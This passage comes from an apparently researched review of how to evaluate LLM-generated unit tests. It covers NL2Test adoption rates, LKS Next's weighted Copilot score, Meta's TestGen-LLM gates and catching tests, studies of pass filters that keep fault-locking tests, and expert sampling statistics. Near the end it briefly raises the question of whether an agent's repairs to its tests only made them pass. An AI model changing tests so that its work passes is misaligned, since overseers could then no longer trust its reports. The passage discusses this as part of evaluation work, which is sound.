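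This is unusually direct support for the engineers' side of the puzzle. Tests with almost the same coverage differed in how much they helped people repair a program. What set the tests apart was their names, data and comments, which reviewers notice and coverage tools ignore. However, the study covered only two classes and found a clear benefit in only one. EvoSuite's tests were also exceptionally hard to read, and current models usually choose sensible names without help, so better wording would probably help less now. The participants also only fixed programs and did not have to maintain the tests.

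### Adoption as a judgement of quality

Engineers also judge tests by deciding whether to use them. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes NL2Test, a tool at a large internet company. An engineer describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as adding a hashtag to a user's favourites, and records the network traffic while carrying it out. The tool picks out the relevant requests, which may be 2 of more than 300. It replaces recorded values, such as user IDs, with ones the test looks up as it runs, and then adds assertions.

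From March to December 2025, NL2Test generated 3,196 test scripts and engineers adopted 2,730 of them, or 85.4%. The rate varied widely between business lines. Two lines with fast-changing content adopted 55.6% and 50.0%, because engineers had to rewrite assertions about the changing data. Two others adopted 30.8% and 0%. Their services rely heavily on unusual communication formats that the tool could not interpret, and engineers preferred rejecting the resulting scripts to repairing them. You et al. don't report how many scripts each line received, so the 0% could reflect very few scripts.

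Adoption has advantages as a form of expert review. The engineers knew the services and their intended behavior, and unlike raters in an experiment, they would have to work with the tests they accepted. They also made more than 3,000 decisions. The low adoption rates are also informative, because engineers at the same company turned down tests that didn't work for them.

The same tests can have a high adoption rate and a low expert rating, because engineers compare a test with the alternatives they have, while raters compare it with a good test. One team said that automating a single endpoint (one address through which programs call a service) used to take three hours, and that with the tool they could automate several in one hour. An engineer saving that much time might sensibly accept a test that would get 2 out of 5 for maintainability.

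Adoption, too, may depend on coverage. The researchers interviewed the heads of eight testing teams. Six gave clearly positive feedback, and four of those six cited coverage figures as support. One reported that coverage of their team's most important interfaces had risen from 14.87% to 100%. Teams that have to raise coverage have a reason to adopt tests that do so, even if the assertions are weak.

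NL2Test's design also encourages acceptance. Its developers found that users preferred a runnable draft of lower quality to a more accurate process that stopped halfway. The tool generally removes uncertain assertions, because unstable ones would make the test fail for no good reason. This makes the scripts more dependable, but they can check less. In a trial on 51 scenarios, one script searched for the game Dota2 and checked only that there were some results, while the engineers' own script also checked that the title contained "Dota2". The researchers counted the weaker script as a usable draft. Acceptance rates also leave out the worst output when a tool, like Meta's, discards failing tests before an engineer sees them.

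Habit and trust also affect adoption. Engineers first tried NL2Test on less important features, and it contributed a modest share of new tests for about six months. At its peak it produced 57% of all new tests at the company. Use was voluntary, so this growth suggests engineers found it worthwhile. It doesn't show that every adopted test was good, because people check less carefully once they trust a tool.

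You et al. treat adoption as evidence that the scripts needed little or no editing, but don't report how much engineers changed them before accepting them. Several teams said adopted tests had caught real faults, including logic errors and missing data, though the paper gives no numbers. It also doesn't report how many of the 2,730 scripts were still in use months later or how much work they took to maintain.

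## Evaluation designs that combine the two

An engineer deciding whether to keep a generated test weighs coverage, correctness and future upkeep together, and nobody else can see how much each counted. A formal evaluation has to make the weighing explicit. It can combine automatic and expert scores into a weighted total, or use automatic checks to remove unusable tests before engineers read the rest. It can also measure every suite automatically and have experts score only a random sample.

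### One weighted total

*Tracking the Moving Target* describes a total of this kind at LKS Next, a mid-sized Spanish software consultancy. In 2024 the company wanted to know whether its developers should generate tests with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can run on several language models. The researchers chose seven Java functions that resemble the company's everyday work, including a method that assembles a rental record from several objects and a database, a bonus calculator with nested conditions, and a prime number checker. They avoided code with public tests because a model may repeat tests from its training data.

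The company's quality assurance engineers wrote a reference suite for each function, and a team leader checked it. Business experts also verified the functions' documentation, which went into the prompt along with the code. The models therefore had a source for the expected results other than the code.

Half of the total comes from the experts. For each function, they identify the groups of inputs that the code should treat alike, the boundary values, the tests that should run one body over several inputs, and the scenarios in their own suite. A generated suite's score on each measure is the share of these items that it reproduces. The automatic half gives up to 40 points for the average of three kinds of coverage and test isolation, and up to 10 for proper set-up and clean-up code. It deducts points for compilation errors and for warnings from SonarQube, a program that checks code without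 running it:

Total = 10U + 40A + 50E − 20(c / c_max) − 5(w / w_max)

U is the share of tests with proper set-up, A is the average of the four automatic measures, and E is the average of the four expert measures. The numbers of compilation errors and warnings are c and w, and c_max and w_max are the highest values of c and w among the compared runs.

The table shows the published results. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out the March run.

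| Run (2024) | Compilation errors | Line coverage | Expert average | Total | Total without the March run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 31 | 39.1% | 54.8% | 32.4 | – |
| GPT-4, May | 3 | 65.6% | 65.3% | 68.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-o, December | 2 | 70.1% | 77.0% | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| o1-preview, December | 0 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| o1-mini, December | 7 | 28.6% | 84.6% | 63.8 | 47.7 |
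| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December | 0 | 95.7% | 87.7% | 90.7 | 89.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini is the odd one out. It had the lowest line coverage of all six runs and the third-highest expert average. Its total is made up as follows:

| Part of the total | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and clean-up | 10 × 0.857 | 8.57 |
| Coverage and isolation | 40 × (0.2857 + 0.2857 + 0.2857 + 1) / 4 | 18.57 |
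| Expert measures | 50 × 0.8459 | 42.30 |
| Compilation errors | −20 × 7/31 | −4.52 |
| Static warnings | −5 × 10/45 | −1.11 |
| Total | | 63.81 |

o1-mini's coverage was 28.57%, or two sevenths, on all three coverage measures, probably because the tests for two functions reached full coverage and the tests for the other five did not run. Those failures lowered its score by about 26 points, 21 for missing coverage and 4.5 for the seven errors. It still received 42 points on the expert measures, because an engineer can find a boundary value in a test file whether or not the file compiles.

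High marks for design can therefore offset tests that don't run. If LKS Next had scored each function separately and given zero to tests that did not compile, o1-mini could have got at most 28.6 out of 100. Whether that would be fairer depends on how the company uses the tests. A developer working alongside Copilot may fix a missing import in seconds and end up with a well-designed suite, but nobody is there to fix it when an agent adds tests overnight.

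The ranking also depends on the weights. If the company had moved ten points from coverage and isolation to the expert measures, o1-mini would have scored 67.6 and overtaken the May run of GPT-4, at 67.2. *Tracking the Moving Target* reports that the improvement over time persists under different weightings. That is plausible, because o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at or near the top on most measures, but the order of the weaker runs could still change with the weights.

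Another problem is that the penalties depend on which runs are compared, because the formula divides each run's errors by those of the worst run. In March 2024 GPT-4 made 31 compilation errors, so o1-mini lost only 4.5 points for its seven. Without that GPT-4 run, o1-mini is the worst and loses the full 20 points. Its penalty for warnings also rises slightly, and its total drops from 63.8 to 47.7 although its tests are the same. A company with a pass mark of 60 would accept o1-mini in one comparison and reject it in the other. The ranking of the remaining runs doesn't change in this case. A fixed scale, such as the share of functions whose tests compile, would avoid the problem.

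The usual puzzle is that experts are unimpressed by tests with high coverage, but o1-mini's tests have low coverage and score well with experts. This is largely because the expert measures mostly count which cases a suite includes, and give little or no weight to clear names, sensible structure or duplicated set-up. The nearest thing to a maintainability score is a deduction of at most five points for static warnings. An evaluation can therefore give experts half the weight and still leave out much of what reviewers complain about.

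The results also mix changes in the models with changes in the prompt. GPT-4's total rose from 32.4 to 68.0 between March and May, after the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompt. In the final version, they demanded 100% coverage and warned the model that somebody would check the result. They apparently refined the prompt on the same seven functions they used for scoring, so the totals may be higher than the models would achieve on new code.

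### Gates before the reviewers

With a gate, a later mark cannot make up for a failed check. Meta's TestGen-LLM, the tool whose coverage filter would have rejected two good tests of `Parcel`, is a well-documented example. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, explain how it adds tests to test classes that engineers have already written for the Instagram and Facebook apps. Two language models propose the tests, and each proposal has to meet four conditions in order:

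1. It builds as part of the app.
2. It passes on five runs out of five, which removes most flaky tests.
3. It runs at least one line that no existing test runs.
4. An engineer reviews it and accepts it.

The tool discards failing tests because it cannot determine whether the test or the app is wrong. Alshahwan and colleagues think a wrong assertion is the more likely cause.

They tried the tool on 86 test classes from two Instagram products. A class counts as having reached a stage if at least one proposed test got that far:

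| Stage | Share of the 86 classes | Share of classes that reached the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 75% | 75% |
| Also passes reliably | 57% | 76% |
| Also adds line coverage | 25% | 44% |

The success rate of a single test is far lower than these percentages, which are often mistaken for it. During the tool's deployment, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts, or about 4%, produced a test that met all three automatic conditions. Newer models do better on the early checks, but many of their tests still fail. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* reports that 79% of tests for classes and 82% for methods compiled, so a build check alone would discard about a fifth.

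The coverage condition removed more classes than either of the other two. It guarantees that each new test does something measurable, and it removes near-duplicates. In an early trial, engineers received a set of four tests that differed only superficially, so the team then measured the coverage each test added on its own. But the condition also removes good tests. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* that about half of the tests that find simulated bugs do not improve coverage. Alshahwan and colleagues expect a mutation score to be a better condition, but it takes too much computing to use easily at Meta's scale.

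Engineers then judged the surviving tests at three events where teams set time aside to improve their tests, held at the end of 2023. The tool submitted each test as a separate change, so an engineer could accept one and reject another.

| Event | Proposed | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Withdrawn | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
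| Facebook, December | 280 | 144 | 64 | 11 | 61 |
| All | 339 | 196 | 69 | 13 | 61 |

Meta reports that engineers accepted 73% of the tests. This figure apparently excludes tests that nobody reviewed, since 196 of 339 is 58%. The tool improved about 10% of the 1,979 classes on which it ran.

Alshahwan and colleagues report that, of the five tests rejected at Instagram, two had no assertion, two checked more than one behaviour, and one tested a method that only returns a stored value. All five had built, passed five times and raised coverage. In a formal review, an engineer would mark these tests down for correctness and structure, so the final human review caught faults that the earlier gates could not. A simple automatic check for assertions would have removed two of the tests and saved the reviewers' time. The researchers note that even a test without assertions can reveal a crash or give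 an engineer a half-written test to finish.

However, acceptance is a yes-or-no judgement, so the 196 accepted tests may range from excellent to barely adequate. An evaluator can use gates to count the tests that reached a minimum, but must score those tests afterwards to learn how good they are.

### What a pass filter throws away

When the code is faulty, discarding failing tests removes the ones that expose the bug. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, measured this with 287 faulty Python programs that students had written for a course, each with a correct reference solution. They compared GitHub Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without running them, with two tools that filter their tests: CoverAgent, which follows the design of TestGen-LLM, and CoverUp, which tries to repair failing tests. The table counts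 Copilot's suites, the suites the other two kept, and the attempts they rejected.

| Result | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty program, passes on the correct one | 194 | 470, all rejected | 400, all rejected |
| Fails on both | 66 | 1,296, all rejected | 235, all rejected |
| Passes on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes on the faulty program, fails on the correct one | 12 | 171 | 62 |

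The last row counts suites that treat the bug as correct behaviour. They make up 59.6% of the suites CoverAgent kept and 68.1% of CoverUp's, but only 4.2% of Copilot's. This comparison makes filtering look worse than it is, because the filtering tools keep only suites that pass on the faulty program, while Copilot keeps everything. Of Copilot's 27 passing suites, 12 (44%) treat the bug as correct behaviour.

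The first row is stronger evidence against the filter. CoverAgent and CoverUp generated hundreds of tests that exposed a bug and discarded them all. Mathews and Nagappan found the same behaviour with a bug from a real project, the mathematics library SymPy. Its Morse code table gave the wrong code for the digit 1 for more than three years. When the researchers ran the two tools on the faulty version, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

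The student programs were all short and faulty, so a failing test was more likely to be right than it would be in ordinary code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, used a more realistic setting. They took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects and planted small faults in the changed code, keeping only those that the project's own tests missed and that a purpose-written test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then saw the faulty change and had up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the new lines.

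| Generated tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Lock the fault in (pass only on the faulty code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Pass on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Share of failing tests that were right | 14.0% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Share of passing tests that lock the fault in | 20.7% | 10.7% | 29.0% |

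The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. Every change contained a fault, but only one in seven to nine failing tests revealed it, so Meta's assumption that a failing test is probably wrong holds. But the filter based on that assumption deletes every test that reveals the fault, and 11% to 29% of the remaining tests assert that the faulty behavior is correct.

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so that an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test passes only if that error occurs. A developer who later fixed the check would see the test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test was wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through the later pull requests in each project's history, and between 83% and 91% still enforced the faulty behaviour at the end. The projects' own tests eventually caught the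 fault in 36% of SciPy cases, but in only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

Most real changes don't contain a fault that a project's tests would miss. If one change in 20 contained such a fault, and the SciPy rate applied, about 1% of the tests that pass the filter would assert faulty behavior. The share is small, but these tests stay in the suite and accumulate.

The opposite policy, treating every failing test as a bug, causes false alarms. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, an agent wrote three small services, and a second agent that had not seen its work tested them against the specification. The finished programs were correct in all 15 runs, but a rule that blocked the release if any of the second agent's tests failed would have stopped 14 of them. Most of the failures came from a mistake in the researchers' test runner, which could not handle parameterised tests. With that fixed, the rule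 would still have blocked 8 correct programs, and 2 after the researchers also removed the invalid tests. They concluded that a person should see which tests failed, and why, before deciding on a release.

Meta has since built a separate process for failing tests. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which protect a change against later mistakes, from catching tests, which look for new bugs in the change itself. Becker and colleagues describe a system that generates catching tests. A model infers what a proposed change is for and what could go wrong with it. It adds those mistakes to the old code and writes tests that pass on the original version but fail on the altered one. The system then runs the tests on the proposed change, and any test that fails is a candidate catching test.

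Most candidates are false alarms. Fixed rules look for typical causes, such as broken mocks or a test that demands an exact number of calls, and several language models judge whether the failure looks intended. The scores let the team skip about 70% of the manual reviews. The researchers believe they missed no real bugs as a result, but they did not prove it. Engineers first get a short message, without the test, that describes how the behaviour has changed and asks whether they expected it. Answering usually takes a few minutes.

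From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 candidates. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. That rate of about one in five is low for an automatic gate, but high enough to justify a few minutes of an engineer's time. An evaluation can do the same on a small scale by setting failing tests aside and having an expert compare a sample of them with the specification.

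### Expert scores from a random sample

Automated gates may still leave hundreds of suites, but a few experts can estimate how good they all are by reading a random sample. Suppose a coding agent writes 400 suites, and 300 of them build and pass reliably. Experts read a random 30 of the 300 and accept 12. The best estimate is that 40% of the 300, or about 120 suites, are acceptable. Judged only by its 75% pass rate, the agent would have seemed much better.

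A sample of 30 leaves a wide margin. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share accepted, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.4 and n = 30 it runs from 25% to 58%, or from about 74 to 173 acceptable suites. Experts would have to read about 71 of the 300 to know the share to within ten percentage points, and about 166 to know it to within five. At two minutes a test and twelve tests a suite, the 30 suites take one reviewer 12 hours and the 166 take more than 66.

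Thirty suites per agent are also too few for most comparisons. If experts accept 12 of 30 from one agent and 18 of 30 from another, the difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 45. The evaluator can narrow this interval by having both agents write tests for the same 30 functions and comparing the suites in pairs, which accounts for some functions being harder to test than others.

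*Stratifying the sample.* A purely random draw can miss the code that matters most. Suppose 200 of the 300 suites test simple functions and 100 test code that depends on a database. A draw of 30 would include about ten of the database suites, and possibly only five or six. The evaluator can instead draw 15 from each group. If experts accept 9 of the 15 simple ones (60%) and 3 of the 15 database ones (20%), the estimate for all 300 is

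(200 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2) / 300 = 47%.

The sample's acceptance rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, which is too low because the sample contains too many of the difficult suites. Weighting each group by its true size corrects this. Drawing equal numbers from each group does little for the precision of the overall figure, but it shows that the agent handles simple functions three times as well as database code, which an overall rate would hide.

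*Sampling the rejected suites.* The 40% estimate applies only to suites that passed the gates. The other 100 may include tests that failed because they had found a bug, or that needed only a missing import. Suppose experts read 20 of them and find 2 worth keeping. That suggests about 10 of the 100 are worth keeping, which brings the total to 130 of 400, or 33%. The estimate of 10 is rough, since anything from 3 to 30 would be consistent with the sample. Even so, the evaluator can use it to judge whether the gates are rejecting many good suites, which a count of passing tests cannot show.

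*Using the automatic scores.* Every suite that passed has a mutation score, so the evaluator can check whether the sample was typical and adjust the estimate if it wasn't. Suppose the 30 sampled suites average 80% and all 300 average 84%. If the acceptance rate in the sample rises by about one point for each point of mutation score, the adjustment raises the estimate from 40% to 40 + (84 − 80) = 44%. This method, called regression estimation, multiplies the margin of error by about √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the mutation score and the experts' verdicts. The margin shrinks by 29% if r = 0.7, but by only 2% if r = 0.2. The sample therefore also shows how well the mutation score can substitute for expert review on this code. If r is close to zero, the adjustment helps very little, and the evaluator would do better to have experts read more suites.

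*Reporting each dimension.* A single acceptance rate doesn't tell anyone what to fix. Suppose the experts score the 30 suites separately and accept a suite only if it is good enough on every dimension:

| Dimension | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 25 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Structure | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Maintainability | 14 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Good enough on all three | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

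Both agents have the same acceptance rate and the same average across dimensions. Agent A's tests mostly check the right things but will be hard to maintain, so a better prompt or an example of the team's conventions might help. Agent B writes tidy tests that often expect the wrong result, which is more dangerous because a tidy test looks trustworthy. For this reason, Liang and colleagues recommend a profile of separate qualities. *Who Verifies the Builder?* rejects a single trust score on the grounds that nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different evidence.

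The calculation accounts only for sampling error. If the reviewers disagree about what is acceptable, the true uncertainty is larger, so the sampled suites need at least two blinded reviewers and an anchored rubric.

### Matching the measure to the question

An evaluator should decide what the tests are for before choosing a measure. The best evidence differs for each purpose:

| Question | Evidence to collect | What can't answer it |
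|---|---|---|
| Will the tests catch later mistakes in code that is correct now? | Branch coverage and raw mutation score, averaged over many methods, to compare generators; surviving mutants, to improve one suite | The number of tests |
| Do the tests expose bugs that are already there? | Known bugs, with tests written from the faulty version; failing tests that an expert has checked against the specification | Coverage and mutation score |
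| How much work will the tests be to keep? | Expert scores for structure and maintainability; the share of harmless rewrites that break the tests | The pass rate |
| How much effort does a usable test take? | The share of tests that build and pass; minutes of review and repair | Coverage |

The first two rows follow the advice of Zhao and colleagues, who also recommend reading pass rates as a measure of cost, because a high rate means only that the model wastes less of its output. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* similarly treats indicators such as test code complexity as evidence of how easy the tests are to maintain, not of how well they find faults.

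To test a generator on existing bugs, the evaluator needs the faulty and repaired versions of a program and must show the generator only the faulty one. It is best to write down the intended behaviour first, because the generator and the reviewers both need a source for it other than the code. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tests that an agent wrote from the specification before seeing the program caught most of the faults it detected. Working from the specification also led the agent to ask about rules the document had left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid.

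A suite can score well on faults simply by being too strict. Liang and colleagues therefore propose running it on two collections of programs, one correct and one faulty, and reporting a figure for each:

DetectFault = faulty programs on which the suite fails / all faulty programs

RejectLegal = correct programs on which the suite fails / all correct programs

For `Parcel`, the faulty programs could be the four mutants, and the correct ones could be the original class and a rewrite whose error reads "weight must be above zero" instead of "weight must be positive". If the small suite that killed all four mutants gains a test that expects the original wording exactly, its DetectFault is 4/4, but its RejectLegal is 1/2, because the new test fails on the equally correct rewrite. If the specification doesn't fix the wording, the test is brittle in the sense of Google's guidance, and someone will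 have to repair it even though the code is correct. RejectLegal therefore also helps answer the question about upkeep. It doesn't detect obscure names or confusing set-up, which only a reader can judge.

With the question settled, the steps can follow this order:

1. Write down the intended behaviour and the rubric before generating any tests.
2. Run every test several times, and only then measure coverage, since failing tests can add to it.
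3. Record how many tests the tool attempted, how many built, how many passed and how many it kept.
4. Keep the failing tests and the original versions of any tests that the agent repaired.
5. Calculate the automatic measures for all the tests that passed.
6. Have experts score a stratified random sample of those, plus a smaller sample of the rejected ones.
7. Report the results for each question separately, with the size of each sample.

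An evaluator needs the original tests to check the agent's repairs. Chu and colleagues suggest running the original and repaired tests on the same faults, which would show whether the repairs made the suite better at detecting faults or only made it pass.

These evaluations go out of date quickly. LKS Next decided against the tool in March 2024 but was reconsidering by December, after newer models had scored above 90. Evaluators who expect to repeat the test should store raw counts, such as seven compilation errors in seven functions, because a score that depends on the worst competitor cannot be compared across years. Keeping a few functions out of prompt development also helps, because otherwise a higher total may only show that the prompt has become better suited to the same seven functions.
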